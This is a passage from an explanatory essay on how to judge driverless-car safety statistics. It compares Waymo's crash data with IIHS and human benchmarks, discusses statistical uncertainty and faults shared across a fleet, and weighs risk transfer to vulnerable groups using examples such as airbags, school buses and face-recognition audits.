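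They then read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. Only 159 crashes met that standard, including borderline cases, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas.

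The institute did its own analysis, but it relied on Waymo's mileage data and Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes. The study is still a useful check because it used a different method and found similar results where it overlaps with Waymo's. For crashes that caused an injury, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, and Waymo found 82%.

Injury counts favour driverless cars, however well they drive, because an empty car has no one inside to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats can therefore explain only a small part of the reduction. They also benefit the public if the empty cars don't add much traffic.

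The results by city agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. In San Francisco the sample was larger, with 25 crashes in 16 million miles, yet the reduction there was the smallest of any city with a reduction. In Waymo's data, it is the largest:

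| San Francisco, crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Much of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes, their own figure for San Francisco rises from 35% to 76%. Waymo's cars there seem to have been better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones.

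The rest comes from the benchmark. Waymo counts more injury crashes per mile for its own cars than the institute does, because it includes every alleged injury, however slight. But its rate for human drivers is more than five times the institute's. One reason is that Waymo adjusts for crashes that people don't report, while Teoh and colleagues do not. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%, so Waymo in effect divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

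Geography explains much of the remaining difference. The institute's benchmark covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive during the study. Waymo's benchmark covers only the counties where the company operates. It also uses Chen and colleagues' weighting by taxi mileage, which alone raises the San Francisco benchmark by 10% to 47%. The two studies also cover different years, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the official mileage for human drivers in San Francisco changed so sharply in 2024 that it may contain an error.

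Waymo's benchmark matches the streets its cars use more closely, so the institute's figures probably understate the benefit in San Francisco. The weak point in Waymo's figures is the national estimate of unreported injuries, which nobody has checked city by city and which the company acknowledges may not fit every city. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 85% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and 74% instead of 82% across all five areas. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes would fall further, from 48% to about 23%. These unadjusted figures are biased against Waymo, because it has to report every injury crash while human drivers leave many unreported.

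### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone who drives on the same streets, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for measuring how driverless cars have changed the danger on those streets, but it is a low bar for judging whether the cars drive well. Teoh and colleagues write that the cars can be compared with how humans actually drive or with how well a human could drive, and that both comparisons are legitimate.

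Comparing a fleet with sober drivers would be a stricter test. If drunk drivers account for a share f of crashes and a share d of miles, the crash rate for sober drivers is (1 − f)/(1 − d) times the average. If f were 30% and d were 2%, the sober rate would be 0.70/0.98, or 71% of the average. A fleet with 82% fewer crashes than the average driver would still have 75% fewer than a sober one. But a fleet that was only 10% better than average would crash 26% more often than sober drivers, while still meeting the requirement of positive risk balance. Real figures are hard to obtain because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

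The relevant comparison also depends on which drivers the cars replace. A robotaxi that takes someone home from a bar may replace a drunk driver, and one that takes a traveller to the airport may replace a professional driver. Waymo says no public data exist on the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, so it cannot compare its cars with those drivers.

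The comparison also depends on the cars, roads and weather involved. Koopman and Widen imagine an analyst comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average driver in a 12-year-old car who also has to cope with snow and dangerous country roads. The automated car could have a better safety record without driving any better. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone.

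Such differences can reverse a result. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by the transport researcher Noah Goodall of a driver-assistance feature that steers and brakes while a human supervises. The raw crash rate was lower with the feature on than with it off, but after adjustment it was an estimated 11% higher. A feature that makes every road more dangerous can still have a lower average crash rate if people use it mainly where crashes are rare, as with the invented fleet that moved most of its driving to highways.

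Cars with the feature on still had a much better record than the American fleet as a whole, which on average lacks comparable safety equipment. Koopman and Widen use the term *risk subsidy* for cases where equipment such as automatic emergency braking lowers the crash rate and the automation cancels part of that reduction. If the equipment cut crashes from 100 to 70 and the automation raised them by 11%, there would be about 78 crashes. The automated cars would crash 22% less often than the average car, but their owners would be safer with the automation switched off.

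Waymo's record doesn't seem to depend on such an advantage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more modern safety equipment, so newer cars account for only a little of the difference.

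In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will apply another benchmark, judging each crash by whether they believe they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers consider themselves above average, and people who judge this way give a robotaxi no credit for the crashes it prevents. The prediction seems plausible, but the benchmark would be a perverse standard for policy, since it could lead a city to ban cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do, just because the remaining injuries look avoidable.

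### How many miles a claim needs

Crash counts vary by chance even when the danger stays the same. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of them follows a *Poisson distribution*. The probability of seeing exactly k crashes is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the expected number, the rate multiplied by the miles driven. From an observed count, an analyst can work backwards to a 95% interval for μ. The lower limit is the value of μ that would give only a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed, and the upper limit is the value that would give only a 2.5% chance of a count as low.

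Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is somewhere between 85% and 99%. Three crashes are enough to show a reduction here because the difference is so large.

Small samples with smaller differences settle much less:

| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% interval for the difference |
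|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all areas | 3 | 58 | −99% to −85% |
| Police-reportable, San Francisco (IIHS) | 25 | 38.5 | −58% to −4% |
| Head-on with airbag, all areas | 9 | 13 | −68% to +31% |
| Police-reportable, Austin (IIHS) | 2 | 1.9 | −87% to +274% |

(The intervals treat the human rates as exact. Human drivers cover so many miles that chance variation in their crashes barely matters, though errors in the benchmark's method still do.)

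The Austin result is compatible with the cars being anywhere from eight times as safe as human drivers to almost four times as dangerous. In Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles in the city, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19% above that of human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes. In Waymo's much larger sample, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Both early figures were too noisy to establish that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

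In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of them. This is good evidence of safety for common crash types but weak evidence for rare ones, because the study could have missed a substantial increase in those.

Even a count of zero leaves some uncertainty. The probability of no events when μ are expected is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ = −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. After m miles without an event, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/m, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

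Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. With an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. Each death along the way raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) |
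|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

Each row after the first replaces 3.0 with the value of μ that gives a 5% chance of that row's number of deaths or fewer. These values assume that each death is a separate event.

### What the record shows about deaths

By June 2026 Waymo's mileage had nearly reached 275 million, but people had died in crashes involving its cars. News reports and crash records describe at least three fatal crashes:

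- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck him and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported. According to the federal crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, the Waymo was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian.
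- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

*Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The Waymo did not start the chain of events in any of the three fatal crashes. These crashes still belong in the comparison because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light. Removing blameless crashes from only one side would bias the comparison.

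The benchmark also has to measure the same thing as Waymo's record, which counts vehicles in fatal crashes, whereas the figure of 1.09 counts deaths. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo vehicles are known to have been in two up to June 2026. That count excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city outside the data.

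If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, about six fatal crashes would be expected, and a count of two or lower would still occur about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. The evidence favours Waymo but doesn't quite rule out an equal rate. The benchmark is also rough, because it covers whole urban areas and not just the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

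The 95% fall in crashes with a serious injury or death is based on only three Waymo crashes, too few to justify assuming that deaths have also fallen by 95%. If both fatal crashes are among those three, deaths make up a far larger share of the category for Waymo than the roughly one-tenth they make up for human drivers, though three crashes are also too few to establish a pattern.

More driving will narrow the interval. It would exclude the human rate after about 330 million miles if the count of fatal crashes were still two, or after about 400 million if it were three. At its spring 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, the fleet would reach 400 million miles in early 2027.

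### The same fault in every car

All of these intervals assume that crashes are independent. This is roughly true for human drivers, since one person's mistake doesn't make a stranger across town more likely to crash. But cars that run the same software share its faults. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the operator withdrew it. An outside event, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights, could also disrupt hundreds of cars at once.

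Faults of this kind have already occurred. In May 2026, the American road safety regulator announced a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

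When all the cars in a fleet can share a fault, a record without deaths can be almost worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives a billion miles a year and receives one major update each year. Its cars never kill anyone in normal operation, but each update has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a fault that kills 200 people. The fleet would cause an average of 10 deaths a year, yet nobody would die in 19 years out of 20. After a year without a death, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 deaths per billion miles with 95% confidence, although the expected rate is 10.

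The calculation fails because it treats a billion miles as a billion separate trials, when the fleet has tested only one update. In general, suppose the rate of harm varies from one software version to another, with mean λ and variance σ². The number of crashes N over m miles with a single version then has variance

Var(N) = λm + σ²m²

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation, which shrinks relative to the expected number of crashes, λm, as the cars drive more miles. The second term comes from the shared software, and it stays the same size relative to λm however far the cars drive. Only experience with more versions can reduce it. The rule of three applies to versions too, so after 100 updates without a disaster, the chance of one in the next update could still be as high as 3%.

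This makes Waymo's record of past crashes weaker evidence about the safety of its next software version, but it doesn't undermine the record itself. Waymo accepts that these are separate questions and says it evaluates each new release against a set of safety criteria before using it.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected vehicle had received an interim remedy by the time Waymo filed its defect report on the flooding problem. Nobody could correct a bad habit in 3,791 human drivers that quickly. An operator can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing updates in stages. If each update went to 1% of the imaginary fleet first, and the fault became apparent before the other cars received it, expected deaths from a bad update would fall from 200 to 2.

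## Lower total harm with higher risk for some people

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but this could be true even if one group, such as children getting off school buses, were in more danger than before. A *risk transfer* occurs when total risk falls but risk rises for some people. In the invented fleet, the new driving system transferred risk to people in school zones.

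### Koopman and Widen's argument

Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total is not enough to make automated vehicles acceptable. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Total harm can fall while the risk to a distinguishable group of people rises.
2. Such a rise is unacceptable, especially if the group is vulnerable.
3. A fall in total harm is therefore necessary for acceptable safety, but not sufficient.

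They imagine road deaths falling by half, but with every person harmed being a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Noah Goodall, who suggested in 2021 that an automated vehicle might be unacceptable if it killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

The school-zone fleet shows that total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. A list of victims can be misleading about whether this has happened. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 10 of them children, and driverless cars then prevent every adult death but no child deaths. All the remaining victims are children, but children are in no more danger than before, so no risk has been transferred to them.

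Koopman and Widen's school-bus case does involve a transfer of risk, because children at school buses make up a tiny share of road deaths. If 20 of a country's 40,000 road deaths were of this kind, halving the total in the way they describe would increase these deaths a thousandfold, to 20,000. They concede that the example is probably too specific to happen, but they use it to show that halving total deaths would not be enough to establish that a system is acceptably safe.

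Goodall's case is closer to a choice that a regulator might face, but most people are both pedestrians and car occupants. Suppose a person rides in cars r times as much as the average person and walks w times as much, and that each risk is proportional to the amount of riding or walking. In a population of N people, that person's annual risk of death changes by

(100w − 1,000r) / N

In a country of 330 million, annual risk falls by about 1 in 370,000 for someone who rides and walks an average amount (r = w = 1). Risk rises only for people with w greater than 10r, such as someone who walks an average amount but rides less than a tenth of the average amount. For someone who never rides and walks twice the average, it rises by 1 in 1.65 million. The people whose risk rises are therefore a much smaller group than pedestrians as a whole, but they would include many who are too young, too poor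 or too disabled to travel much by car.

### Acceptable to whom?

The premise that such a rise in risk is unacceptable can be read as a prediction about how the public will react or as a moral claim. Koopman and Widen mostly write about what the public and other interested parties are likely to accept, which is an empirical question.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how an automated car should drive. The respondents' choices differed significantly from simple collision avoidance, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This supports the view that people care about who bears a risk as well as how large it is. Goodall's case shifts danger the other way, from occupants to pedestrians, so these respondents might well object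 to it. However, they were choosing a car's position on a screen, which is much easier than deciding whether to give up 900 lives.

As a moral claim, the premise conflicts with Harsanyi's argument, described earlier. People who had an equal chance of being anyone would accept Goodall's trade because it lowers their chance of dying. The main counterargument is that the people who bear the extra risk may get nothing in return. Unlike the car's occupants, who choose to ride and benefit from the journey, a pedestrian on the pavement has not agreed to the risk and may not benefit from it.

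This argument is stronger when the people at higher risk are vulnerable. A commuter who dislikes the risk of riding in a driverless car can take a different car, but a seven-year-old can't choose another way to get off the school bus. Koopman and Widen's list of vulnerable groups also includes road workers, elderly people, people with sensory impairments and people with darker skin.

Even so, the premise is too strong if it forbids any increase in risk. An extra risk of one in a billion to one group would then block a system that saved thousands of lives. Koopman and Widen are more moderate in their final list of criteria. They ask developers to minimise risk transfer in general, but rule out a net transfer only when it falls on disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. Their criteria still leave open how small an increase must be before a regulator can ignore it.

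If at least some risk transfers are unacceptable, a lower total is not sufficient. But it doesn't follow from either premise that a lower total is *necessary*. Someone could accept more deaths now in the hope that faster development would prevent many more later. Koopman and Widen object that this also transfers risk, from future road users to present ones, and that the transfer is ethically controversial because the promised benefits may never arrive.

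### Risk before the event and victims after it

Almost every safety measure harms someone who would have been unharmed without it. A seat belt might trap one driver in a burning car, for example, even though wearing a belt reduced the risk for all drivers and nobody could have known beforehand which one would be trapped. That driver's death is a real loss, but it is not evidence that seat belts transfer risk. A safety measure transfers risk only if it raises a group's risk, as judged before anyone knows who will be hurt.

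Suppose a new braking system lowers the annual risk of death from 10 to 6 in 100,000 for every one of a million people, so deaths fall from 100 to 60. There is no risk transfer, even if some of the 60 would have survived with the old brakes. Now suppose the system works badly on narrow streets, raising the risk from 10 to 12 in 100,000 for the 50,000 residents of the old town and lowering it to 5 for everyone else. About 54 people would die each year, six fewer than in the first case. But even before any crash, the old town's residents could complain that the new brakes had made them less safe.

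The distinction depends on what people know. If engineers later discover that seat belts are dangerous for people with a certain spinal condition, those people become a group whose risk can be estimated in advance. The danger existed before the discovery, but nobody could have protected that group specifically.

In the last second before a crash, a car's software may have to choose between people it can already see. The German ethics commission's rule 9 forbids sacrificing people who have no part in creating the danger, although the commission left some room for reducing the number of innocent victims. Koopman and Widen similarly suggest that the car may brake or steer to reduce harm but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. For instance, it could not avoid a tree by running over a pedestrian, even if hitting the tree would probably kill several passengers. They accept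 that this constraint may not minimise deaths, but they expect such dilemmas to be a small fraction of crashes.

### Airbags

The frontal airbags of the 1990s transferred risk from some people to others, a problem that regulators eventually dealt with. The American crash test then required the bags to protect an unbelted man of average size, so they had to inflate with great force. That force could kill a child sitting close to the dashboard, even in a minor collision.

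Braver and colleagues (1997), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, estimated the effect of passenger airbags on deaths in frontal crashes. With the airbags, deaths among all front-seat passengers were 18% lower than expected, but the risk of death for children under 10 was 34% higher.

According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, airbags had saved about 2,620 people by November 1997. They had also killed 87 people in low-speed crashes, more than half of them children, or about one person for every 30 saved. These totals are strong evidence that airbags were worth having, but they cannot show whether airbags transferred risk from one group to another, because some of the adults killed may have belonged to groups that airbags made safer overall. Only the separate figure for children shows the transfer.

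NHTSA kept the airbags but changed them. In 1997 it let carmakers fit less powerful ones, and from January 1998 some owners could have a switch installed to turn them off, for example if they had to put an infant in the front seat. Safety campaigns urged parents to put children in the back. In 2000 NHTSA required a new generation of airbags and had carmakers test them with dummies the size of infants, young children and small women as well as men.

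Weaker airbags could have shifted some risk back to unbelted adults by protecting them less. But most of the danger from airbags turned out to be avoidable. According to IIHS, inflating airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes by 2008, and nearly 90% of those deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

### Four objections

The most serious objection to a limit on risk transfer is that it can increase total deaths. A regulator who blocked Goodall's vehicles would save 100 pedestrians a year, but 1,000 occupants whom the vehicles would have saved would die. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that avoiding risk transfers may limit the technology's safety benefit.

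The airbag case suggests, as a partial reply, that a regulator can often keep most of the benefit and stop the shift of risk onto some people. Suppose Goodall's vehicles could be redesigned in two years to protect pedestrians. Banning them until then would result in 1,800 more deaths on balance. Allowing them with a firm deadline for the redesign would avoid that net loss and end the pedestrians' extra risk after two years. If no redesign is possible, this reply fails, and the regulator has to decide how many lives fairness is worth. It is hard to refuse a policy that saves 1,000 lives and causes 100 deaths, but much easier to refuse one that saves 101 lives and causes 100 deaths, all among children.

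Critics can also object that every safety measure redistributes risk, so a rule against doing so would forbid them all. This partly confuses changing who is harmed with raising someone's risk. Seat belts change who dies but lower the risk for nearly everyone who wears one, so the rule would allow them. The objection is correct about measures such as closing a street to cars, which can make that street safer but send more traffic past the houses on the next one. Cities do this often, and few people think it is always wrong. A workable rule would therefore have to consider how much the risk rises, whether the people facing the increase were already badly off, and whether a better design was available.

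Another objection is that critics can cherry-pick groups, just as they can cherry-pick rates. Suppose a fleet has made no difference to any of forty groups, and an analyst tests each group with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A critic could even define a group by its outcome, such as "people whom the cars hit", which guarantees that the group was harmed.

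Choosing the groups before seeing the results removes much of this problem, particularly if there is a reason to expect a difference. Children sitting close to an inflating airbag are a good example because the mechanism is obvious. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a weaker example: 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department (15%) took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. This area is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls. Without knowing the number of robotaxi miles and emergency calls there, we can't tell whether the figure reflects heavier exposure or a higher risk per mile or per call.

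People tend to react more strongly to one identified victim than to a larger number of statistical victims, so their dislike of a risk transfer may just be sympathy for a victim in the news.

The crash that led the robotaxi company Cruise to suspend its operations partly supports this objection. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her. The car stopped, lost track of her and then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath. One crash cannot show that pedestrians faced a higher risk from Cruise's cars than from human drivers. But it did show that a car could start moving again without locating the person it had just hit, and engineers could correct that fault without any statistics.

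Judging the risk before anyone is harmed answers much of the objection about identified victims. In Goodall's case, the 100 pedestrians are as anonymous as the 1,000 occupants, so sympathy for a particular person cannot explain any remaining discomfort with the trade-off. That discomfort may still be misguided, but for a different reason.

### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in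 one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The cause was a feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they moved off while its lights were still flashing.

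Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing an increase in such events, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Violations continued after the update, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At 1.5 violations a week, there would have been seven or eight more in the about five weeks of school between the November letter and mid-January. There were five, which could reflect a small improvement or none.

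At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo did.

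On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. It said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the software update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

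Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate of incidents could have risen or fallen, depending on how much the fleet drove before and after it. The first known incident caused by the fault was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA's count runs up to November 2026, the period after the update includes about 35 weeks of school. With equal numbers of incidents before and after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters, and the rate per mile by more, because the fleet was growing. If nine in ten incidents came afterwards, the weekly rate would have roughly doubled.

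Waymo's reply is much less informative if schools or police became less likely to issue citations. The company received 12 citations for the faulty behaviour in the roughly seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November 2025. The period from the end of March to early November 2026 had about 20 weeks of school. By the rule of three, no citations in 20 weeks suggests a rate below 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier one. The true limit is a little higher, because Waymo started the count just after its last citation.

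### Do the violations amount to a risk transfer?

To establish that risk has been transferred, critics would have to show that children at bus stops are in more danger with Waymo's cars on the road than with the human drivers those cars replace. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the recall report gives no figures for this.

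For a rough comparison, human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 14 times per million miles. This rate is an estimated 43.5 million illegal passes in the 2022–23 school year divided by the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. The estimate comes from an American association of state school-transport directors, which has bus drivers count illegal passes on one day and scales the count up to a full year.

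Waymo drove about 20 million miles in Austin between the start of 2025 and the middle of 2026, or about 260,000 a week. At that mileage, 1.5 violations a week is about six per million miles, less than half the human figure. The true gap could be larger or smaller. The human figure includes freeway miles, where school buses don't stop, so the human rate on city streets should be higher. But Austin's count covers only one district's buses and the violations it detected, while the national estimate accounts for every bus in the country.

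These numbers don't show a risk transfer, even in the worst weeks of 2025, and if anything they suggest the opposite. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused. A pause would have prevented Waymo's violations, but some of its passengers would have driven or taken a taxi instead, and human drivers also pass school buses illegally. If the rough rates are right, replacing at least half of the missing Waymo miles with human driving could have increased the total number of illegal passes.

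Violations also don't necessarily cause injuries. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the fault and said its cars' sensors could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. An illegal pass by a car that has detected the children may be less dangerous than one by a driver looking at a phone, but nobody has published data that would settle this. The lack of collisions is weak evidence by itself, because human drivers also pass stopped buses millions of times for every child they kill.

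In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened another investigation. No school bus was reported to be involved, and one injury is too few to estimate an injury rate for children.

The recall was still justified. The fault was real, Waymo could fix it cheaply, and a child could have died before the problem showed up in the company's average injury rate. Repairing a known fault makes sense whether or not human drivers are worse.

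### What public bodies require

According to Koopman and Widen, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has historically looked for a particular behaviour or design defect that it can link to a pattern of incidents, rather than considering a vehicle's overall balance of risk. A good average is therefore no defence. This approach can catch a danger to a small group without a separate rate for that group, but usually only after incidents have accumulated.

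A group of experts appointed by the European Commission went further in 2020. According to Koopman and Widen's summary of its report, the group's first recommendation was that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. This would rule out Goodall's vehicles. It also avoids most of the problem of groups chosen after the fact, because it refers to categories of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists. But it could miss a rise in risk for a smaller group within a category, such as child pedestrians.

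Recommendation 5 suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce inequalities in risk that already exist. This can conflict with minimising the total. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths among car occupants and 20 among cyclists, and a developer can choose between two designs:

| | Occupant deaths | Cyclist deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
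| Design A | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Design B, which gives cyclists more room | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Both designs satisfy recommendation 1, because each makes both groups safer than they are with human drivers. Design A results in two fewer deaths overall, but recommendation 5 favours design B, which halves the danger to cyclists. Choosing B does not transfer risk compared with human driving, though an occupant might think it does compared with A.

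Britain's two law commissions recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not transfer risk onto vulnerable groups. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. Neither aim expressly limits the risk to a particular group. A vehicle that made roads safer for most people but slightly more dangerous for wheelchair users could arguably meet both, so protection for such groups depends on how ministers write the principles and how regulators apply them.

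## Separate rates for each group

A regulator needs a separate rate for each category of road user, the r_g in the formula for the average, to enforce the European experts' recommendation that no category should face a greater risk. Long lists of rates are hard to compare, so analysts often reduce each list to one number. The *worst-group rate* is the highest rate on the list, and the *gap* is the highest rate minus the lowest.

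These measures can each favour a different system. Suppose a company has three versions of a chatbot. Nine-tenths of its users are native English speakers, and the rest learned English later. The table shows invented rates of users harmed per 1,000:

| Version | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | Average | Worst-group rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.3 | 8 | 3 |
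| C | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 0 |

Version A has the lowest average harm rate, B has the lowest rate for the worst-affected group, and C has the smallest gap between groups. Choosing between A and B is hard because, with a million users, B harms 200 fewer second-language speakers than A but 1,800 more native speakers. C is a worse choice than B because it harms more people in both groups. A large gap is a good reason to investigate a system, but closing the gap is a poor goal in itself.

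### Faces, X-rays and pedestrians

The best-known disaggregated rates come from an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, ran three products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They split the errors by sex and skin type:

| Product | Overall error | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
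|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures depend heavily on who is in the photographs. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in this set, but 4.4% of those in IJB-A, an established set of test photographs. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, Microsoft's product would have had an overall error rate of about 2.2% on a set with IJB-A's mix of people.

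Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have been misleading. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but fewer than 1% of darker-skinned men.

Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African photographs and nobody from the other groups. Those photographs were comparable in resolution to the European ones, so the generally lower resolution of the African pictures could explain only some of the errors. *Gender Shades* leaves open whether skin colour itself was the cause, since darker skin may have gone along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data.

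All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. These results suggest that publicity helped, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much their products improved over the same period.

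NIST, the American standards institute, reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now includes a running table of how the algorithms' error rates vary by age, sex and race.

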